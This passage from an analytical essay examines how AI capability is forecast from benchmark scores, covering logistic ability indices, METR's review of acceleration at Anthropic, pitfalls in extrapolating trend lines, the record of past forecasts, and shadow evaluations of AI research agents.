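They start from a simple picture. A model far too weak for a benchmark scores 0%, a model far too strong scores 100%, and in between the score rises roughly in line with ability. A logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR uses for time horizons, joins these three stretches smoothly. If a model has ability *C*, and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *α*, the expected score is

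score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. Solving the equation for ability gives

*C* = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*

Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one. Their scores can't be compared directly, but they can be compared indirectly through a third model tested on both.

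| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Linking model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | – | 73% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. We assume for now that the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1.

1. The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0.
2. The linking model scores 88% there. Since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, its ability is 2.
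3. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, and ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. The hard benchmark must therefore be one unit above the linking model, at 3.
4. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit above that, at 4.

The new model is four units ahead of the old one. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model would score 5% on the hard one.

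The new model's estimated ability depends on the assumed slope. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and the new model's ability only 3. A second linking model could help determine the slope. If its ability, estimated from the easy benchmark, were 3, it should score 50% on the hard one with a slope of 1, and 73% with a slope of 2.

Ho and colleagues estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best match 1,324 scores. They leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these models link few benchmarks. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit uses no release dates, so any steady rise in estimated ability over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption about progress.

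Converting benchmark scores to a common ability scale is least reliable near the top and bottom of a benchmark. On WinoGrande, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.08 units of ability, but a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to 0.53. A few mislabelled questions could therefore greatly change a strong model's estimated ability if the model had no other scores. At the other end, few models do well on the newest benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

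### A forecast for October 2028

On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues extended this line three years and got a score of about 4.4 for October 2028. Adding three years of growth at 0.55 per year to GPT-5's score gives 4.3, and the two ends of the interval give 4.0 and 4.7.

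These numbers are hard to interpret by themselves, so Ho and colleagues also converted them to METR time horizons. Ability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks captures something that single benchmarks don't.

However, the conversion is much too sensitive to errors in ability for a three-year forecast. One extra unit of ability multiplies the predicted horizon by 40, so an error of 0.2 units roughly doubles or halves it. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting an ability score of 4.4 into their published formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The forecast also assumes that a relationship found among models with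 horizons of a few hours at most will hold for tasks that take months.

Ho and colleagues tested the method by making a forecast as if it were September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared just after the cut-off, and every model that then set a new record was one of them. They chose the date for this reason, as close to a worst case. The small error is reassuring, but the test covers only one year, and they use the method to forecast three years ahead.

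The trend may also have accelerated before that date. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines instead of one, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Three more years at the faster rate would take GPT-5's score to 4.7, the top of the range above. They treat the break with caution because, in a test on synthetic data, their method usually found a real doubling of the growth rate within two or three months but also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none.

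### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same method to continuously updated data and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses larger numbers than the paper does. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated less, by 40%, starting in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures and again linked it to reasoning models. It also noted that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

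One number is enough to describe a model's ability only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything, which is mostly true. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that adding a second number improves the description considerably. Burnham named this second number "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

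This seriously limits the index's usefulness for forecasting AI research. Two models can have the same score even though one is much better at the coding and experiments that this research requires. The index can also rise because models have improved at mathematics, while the skill that holds back automated research has not improved. Clark's table at least shows progress on each skill separately.

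The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. Like Clark's mosaic, the index does not remove errors that checkable tasks share.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which METR calls AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one line to its earlier leading models and another to its later ones, then divides the second slope by the first.

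This ratio matters to Anthropic because it has set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold and invited METR to examine that claim, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who covered the study for 80,000 Hours.

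METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Its list of the data it saw, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and the amount of code people merged. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive. Anthropic did not pay for the work, since METR takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give METR free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

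METR estimates that Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR said that benchmark progress over the past year equalled that of the two years from October 2023. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

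Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies well inside both ranges, so the estimate cannot show whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic said in its August report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, so the statement was correct, but METR said the report "overall understates" the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

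Some of the evidence for a steeper line comes from unreleased models. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Zvi thinks that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with growth otherwise unchanged, could still explain the results from the released models alone, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. People who follow only public releases will therefore see a change of slope later than the company does, and will have less evidence for it.

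### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not the share of research that AI does. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. On this reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

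METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. The timing also suggests that AI contributed, because the line steepens around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR also says causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens this evidence.

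Anthropic's employees give far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. If a project is half people's work and half waiting for experiments to run, making the people 12 times as fast without shortening the wait makes the project only 1.85 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals is therefore compatible with a doubling for the company, though this does not show that either number is right.

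Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code merged instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line was as useful and concise as before. This is a big assumption because AI-written code can easily be longer than necessary. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

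Anthropic's redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could publish its conclusions and say which ones depended on missing material. METR concedes that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

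Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Both reasons for secrecy are plausible, but the 80% is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people rather than a measurement.

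### Whether a steeper line means faster research

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for this jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's own figures give a similar result. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company put the earlier trend at about 13.6 index points a year and Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above it. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate would add 25.8 points in a year. Subtracting the 5.8-point jump leaves 20, or 1.5 times the old rate. This is only a rough check, since Anthropic fitted the trend to eight models, some of which came out after October 2025. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old line, though it came out after Mythos Preview. If faster research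 had been improving all of the company's models by then, Opus 4.7 should have been further above the line.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index was the main part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but it gives other people no new reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4. METR's checks are more helpful for that. It changed the statistical method, the set of benchmarks and the models included, and almost every version still gave a ratio of around 2. This makes a fluke unlikely, but a real jump caused by a larger training run would still show up in most of these checks.

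Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Epoch's index follows the best model from any company, while Anthropic's line follows only its own models. If the best models improve by 10 points in a year and a company that started five points behind draws level, its own line rises by 15 points even though the frontier has not sped up. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, and that catching up could be the reason. Anthropic's models may also have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the catch-up explanation with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced that the result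 was right.

Epoch found an earlier break in April 2024, when the growth rate also nearly doubled. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, a new way of training and using AI, and few people would attribute the change to AI doing the research. Since one good idea can steepen the trend, linking a steeper trend to automation requires other evidence, such as METR's interviews and internal records.

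If the doubling is real and training compute did not cause it, research must have sped up by more than the index did. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year, leaving about 0.25 for growth in compute. If Anthropic's progress was once divided the same way, 1.9 times the old rate is 1.05 units a year. If compute still contributes 0.25 of that, algorithms have to contribute 0.8, or 2.7 times as much as before. The estimate of 0.3 is very uncertain, and with its plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5, the increase could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends partly on compute, according to its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The doubling therefore needs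 stronger evidence than a modest change of slope would, though METR changed its mind after seeing the internal data.

The index's focus on checkable tasks may exaggerate the acceleration, but METR also sees reasons why the estimate could be too low. For example, models' mathematics scores have not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems. The large gap Naam found between extrapolated time horizons and those inside companies suggests that the estimate could instead be too high.

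Later scores could help decide between Ord's reading and METR's. The old trend was 13.6 points a year. A rate 1.4 times as fast would add 19 points by October 2027, and a rate 1.9 times as fast would add 26. The seven-point gap equals half a year of progress at the old rate. But another unusually large training run before then would cause another jump, and outsiders would again have trouble distinguishing it from faster research.

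## How trend lines from a few benchmarks go wrong

An index such as Epoch AI's draws on hundreds of scores, but many extrapolations use only the record scores on one benchmark over a year or two, or put several such series side by side. These trend lines could mislead even if no task had leaked into the training data and every model ran in the same scaffold.

### Scores with a ceiling

OSWorld tests AI models on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. Extending that trend in a straight line adds another 48.1 points in 2026, so the projected score passes the maximum of 100% around the end of July and reaches 121% by December.

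A logistic curve avoids this absurdity. The log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), rose from −1.13 to 0.97. Adding the same 2.10 again gives 3.07, which is a score of 96%. But this assumes a ceiling of 100%, and early scores say very little about where the ceiling is. Suppose the best score on some benchmark is 2% at first and 4% six months later. Logistic curves with different ceilings can both pass through these points:

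| Time since the first score | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| 2 years | 26% | 22% |
| 3 years | 60% | 39% |
| 4 years | 86% | 47% |

Nobody could tell the curves apart after one year, but after four they differ by 39 points.

Inspecting a benchmark's tasks instead of the curve can help people find its ceiling, but such estimates are often rough. Epoch AI found that 87% of SWE-bench Verified tasks had been solved by at least one model. Mythos Preview later averaged 93.9%. Counting solved tasks can underestimate the ceiling because a task that no model has solved yet may still be solvable. On RE-Bench, where 1 is a strong expert's score, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) assumed a maximum of 1.67, while Epoch AI calculated 1.82 from the limits for each task. Some forecasters in Epoch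 AI's data had predicted scores above 1.82.

Time horizons have no built-in maximum, but their growth could still level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models without fixing its ceiling in advance. The fitted curve reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow and the horizon is half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of a little over two hours, so the fitted ceiling must have been below about five hours, or about eight after allowing for METR's later change of tasks. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month as Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

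The S-curve had fitted the old data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, so the models with the longest horizons dominated those figures. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold adds only about 11 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the hundredfold error count much more. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

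They also offer a more plausible model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language ability by another for reasoning. Under this model, progress on reasoning starts to slow in June 2026, and growth ends without another breakthrough. Its forecast hardly differed from METR's until July 2026, so the results from that spring do not refute it. In its November update, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially on longer tasks, which is evidence against a plateau so far.

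The data also can't rule out faster growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's task results, and all four fit about equally well. If the logarithm of the horizon keeps rising in a straight line, AI reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033. If the line bends upwards, the range is July 2028 to March 2032. Researchers can often choose between curves by testing them on data they held back, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the relationship between task length and success. To choose between curves over time, they would need the scores of future models.

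### A handful of record scores

Trend lines usually follow the best score so far, which leaves few points to fit. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) covers eight years of progress with 27 scores. Its main milestones include nine scores on SWE-bench Verified, but four of these are from July 2026, so the nine cover only six dates.

For a straight line fitted to *n* scores, the standard error of its height at date *x* is

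*s* √(1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

where *s* is the typical distance of a score from the line and *x̄* is the average date. The second term grows quickly as the forecast moves away from the data. Suppose six scores are spread evenly over a year and typically lie 5 points from the line. One year after the last score, the 95% interval for the line is plus or minus 26 points. With 24 scores over the same year, it would be plus or minus 11.

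Record scores are also slightly too high on average, because a lucky run is more likely to set a record. If five equally good models have random errors of about 2 points, the highest score should be 2.3 points above their true level on average. With 20 such models, the gap is 3.7 points. A year with more releases can therefore produce a new record without any progress, though the effect is small compared with a rise from 24.5% to 72.6%.

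Some points on the chart are very uncertain. METR (2026) at first gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, partly because it was running short of hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for models at that time. If the horizon were calculated from those tasks alone, going from 7 successes to 9 would nearly double it, assuming a typical slope (*β* = 0.6) for METR's curve. The full calculation uses all the tasks, so the real effect would be smaller.

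The models attempt the same tasks and share some of these errors, so comparisons between models are a little more precise than a reader would infer from the separate intervals. Forecasters can also use models that never set a record. Pimpale and colleagues first extrapolated a general measure of ability, then used all the models to estimate how that ability translates into a benchmark score. On past data, this method's typical error was 8.2 points, versus 12.5 for extrapolating the benchmark directly from release dates. But some of these tests covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2028.

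### Which benchmarks people see

Benchmark developers look for tasks that current models fail but might soon solve. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, recommended testing a few difficult tasks first and moving to another project if models solve them. Even then, models can catch up before the benchmark is ready. Tom Adamczewski, who was building a software benchmark called MirrorCode, said that models had already saturated many of the tasks from its early phase.

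This choice of tasks makes fast rises likely even if AI improves at a steady, modest rate. Suppose a gain in ability adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every benchmark. A score of 2% then rises by about 3 points, a score of 50% by 23 and a score of 95% by 3. If developers keep making benchmarks on which models will soon score around 50%, several will always have steep curves, so steepness alone is not evidence that progress has sped up.

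A benchmark also has to become well known before people are likely to include it in a trend line. Suppose scores on 100 benchmarks rise by an average of 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of 15, and only the benchmarks whose scores rise by more than 20 points become well known. About 25 would qualify, and their scores would rise by an average of 29 points a year, nearly three times the average for all 100.

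The size of this effect is hard to measure because few scores exist for forgotten benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major AI developers. They kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had enough recent scores, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. These rules make sense for a study of saturation, but they exclude benchmarks that developers tried once and never mentioned again.

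Benchmarks can also omit whole kinds of task. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that METR's original suite left out areas where models did badly. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often finish coding tasks that take people 50 minutes, but it failed almost all the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, many of which take people a few minutes.

If testers drop a benchmark because scores have stalled well below the ceiling, the remaining benchmarks make progress look faster than it is. Dropping a saturated benchmark, one that models have mastered, doesn't cause this problem, because the missing plateau would only have reflected the maximum score. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation but concede that the two are often hard to tell apart.

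A study of 60 benchmarks rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the gap between the best and fifth-best models was small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. This count depends heavily on how the uncertainty is estimated. To stop very large tests from dominating, the study used the square root of the number of questions, so a 500-question test counts as having about 22. If the top five models on such a test score between 88% and 90%, its saturation index is 0.96 out of 1, or "very high". Using all 500 questions gives 0.36, or "moderate". Switching methods left just 18% of the benchmarks in the same category but hardly changed their order, so the finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is much firmer than the count of 29.

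Choosing benchmarks before the results are known is the best answer to the charge that they were picked because their scores rose. For the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the organisers chose five benchmarks in this way for 2025, and the best scores rose on all of them. Selection after the fact cannot explain those rises, although the organisers chose benchmarks that were already well known.

### How many benchmarks the trends are worth

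Benchmark trends are not independent, because the same few companies' models are tested on every benchmark and one new training method can raise all their scores together. These trends therefore corroborate one another less than independent trend lines can. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count corroboration between independent trend lines as a strength of extrapolation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND.

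The effective sample size shows how much this matters. If *n* measurements have errors of equal size, and *r* is the correlation between any two of the errors, their average is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent measurements. Clark's table has seven rows. Seven benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | 7 benchmarks count as | 40 benchmarks count as |
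|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However many benchmarks a forecaster adds, the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for the scores themselves. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single component explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. If all the benchmarks were equally correlated, the effective number of benchmarks would be 1 divided by that share, or about 1.25.

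But the formula requires the correlation between errors, which nobody can observe directly. General ability would also produce correlated scores. If models get better at reasoning and at noticing their own mistakes, they should improve at fixing bugs, rerunning papers and tuning other models at the same time. Each benchmark could then be measuring real ability, and their rising together would support the forecast. Using the correlation between scores in the formula assumes that everything the benchmarks share is error, which is the point in dispute.

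Some of the correlation also comes from time. Almost any two skills will look related when the comparison includes models from both 2023 and 2026, because the newer models are better at both. A better test is whether a model that beats the trend on one benchmark also beats it on others released at about the same time. The evidence is mixed, since a single number describes most models fairly well but doesn't reflect the Claude models' particular strength in coding.

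### Telling general ability from shared training

The main alternative explanation for scores rising together is that several companies train their models on bug fixes, Kaggle problems and other tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Scores would then rise without a similar improvement on other tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of the 60 they studied were private. Keeping a test's questions hidden stops developers from training on its answers, but they can still train on thousands of similar questions.

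A better test would compare an older and a newer model on an unfamiliar kind of task written after both had finished training. The newer model should lead by about as much as it does on familiar benchmarks of similar difficulty if general ability explains the trend, but most of that lead should disappear if shared training explains it. Researchers would need several such tasks, each new in more than its wording, because a single one could happen to suit either model.

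Developers could also test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with practice on a certain kind of task and one without. If the copy without practice improves almost as much on that task, the gain comes from something more general. A smaller version of the experiment is already possible with the small open model that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned for PostTrainBench. Testing that model on CORE-Bench and MLE-Bench before and after fine-tuning would show whether the practice helped with anything else. The companies that train the leading models hold most of the data needed for the full experiment but have little commercial reason to publish it.

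### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2025 are a good test because people made them before the results existed. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made statistical extrapolations to January 2026 for three of the same benchmarks. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 scores, which some survey respondents had not seen.

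| Benchmark | Starting score | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The survey did well overall. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, its median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. The RE-Bench result is less certain than the others because it comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks.

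The survey and the statistical method both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and greatly underestimated them on Cybench, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Some respondents expected rapid gains on SWE-bench because it was on the steep part of its S-curve, and put the ceiling at about 90%. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores that suggested dangerous hacking abilities.

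A forecast's error can look quite different when measured in time rather than in score. Pimpale and colleagues expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Mythos Preview passed 90% in April, so a forecast that had been 6 points too high in January was about a month early. They also expected RE-Bench to reach 1 around December 2026, and it did so at least a year sooner. That result was still inside their interval, but the interval spanned almost eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

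The best-known overestimate comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that forecasters published in April 2025. It predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a starting score of 72% and an actual best of 74.5%, so the score rose by less than a fifth of the predicted gain. No model passed 85% until Mythos Preview in April 2026.

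Other parts of the scenario did better. It predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by about August 2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* doubted that OpenAI's new ChatGPT Agent would reach that milestone. *Checking in on AI-2027* argues that the forecast came true about a month late, when a system built on GPT-5 passed the predicted score. However, that system ran ten attempts and was tested on a revised version of OSWorld.

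AI Futures Project, which includes people who wrote the scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would give 75%, and taking their median 84%. The group prefers the 65% figure because almost half of the individual predictions concerned computing power. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error.

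In 2026, forecasts were more often too slow than too fast. The S-curve of Ge and colleagues was too low within weeks, and Cotra abandoned her January forecast in March for the same reason. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research almost doubled their probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, because progress on large, easy-to-check software projects had been faster than expected. Someone who had slowed their forecast after the SWE-bench miss of 2025 would have had to speed it up again within months.

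These forecasts are mostly about scores on named benchmarks a year or less ahead. The same survey respondents were much less accurate about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

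## From checkable tasks to open-ended research

Almost every score behind these trends comes from a task that a program can mark. Naam argues that requiring automatic marking tilts benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work, even within computer science. Open-ended research also gives developers much less to train models on, because a team may need months to find out whether a direction was worth choosing.

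Gains on checkable tasks could still carry over to open-ended research, because research involves a lot of coding. But even in coding, passing a check is an imperfect sign of quality. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

### Bradley's objection

In his reply to Clark's essay, Herbie Bradley accepts most of the benchmark evidence but doubts that current kinds of models have the taste and creativity to choose a research direction. He thinks choosing a direction includes imagining what might be possible and working backwards to a first experiment.

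Bradley thinks there are far too many possible ideas for a company to compensate well for poor taste by treating research as a search problem and testing more of them. Suppose one plausible idea in 1,000 succeeds, and an experienced researcher can narrow the field until one in 20 does. The researcher needs about 20 tests per success and an agent without taste needs about 1,000, so the agent has to use a fiftieth of the resources on each test to keep up. That may be possible for kernels, but hardly for ideas that each need a large training run. Bradley expects only a modest overall speed-up if agents lack creative insight.

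Clark replied that he was very confident about engineering but had little evidence about paradigm-shifting insights. Even if AI improved only at engineering, he expected major changes, such as companies that move faster with fewer people. Bradley agreed about the economic effects. But this reply doesn't support the 60% forecast, because if AI does the engineering while people choose the directions, AI isn't building its own successor. The forecast also needs Clark's premise that most AI progress takes little insight.

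Bradley also suggested that models might have original ideas because they know many fields and may find connections that specialists miss. He expected more from them in mathematical topics, such as optimizers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training), than in improving data, which he thinks depends heavily on taste. This loosely fits the earlier MLS-Bench result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in optimization but fell short of them overall.

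Models may already have some research taste. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. However, the systems did not have to come up with the ideas or a benchmark for comparing them.

### Two unpublished papers

Some developers test open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review. One of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this weak evidence, because papers cost little to generate and developers can leave rejections unreported. If reviewers accept a poor paper one time in ten, a developer who submits ten poor papers has a 65% chance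 of at least one acceptance.

Their alternative is a "shadow evaluation", in which researchers with an unpublished paper give an agent the paper's main question, but not their findings or any hint of a promising approach. They later review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have seen the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the old, for models that make predictions from tables of data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in the OpenClaw scaffold, with $3,000 for model fees, separate GPU credits, and web access. It had five days, which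 the team extended to six when the first drafts fell short.

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU servers, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

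The agents also started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' early approaches, but judged those ideas badly. In the personas run, the agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after about five hours. In the other run, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial data, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their fee budget unspent.

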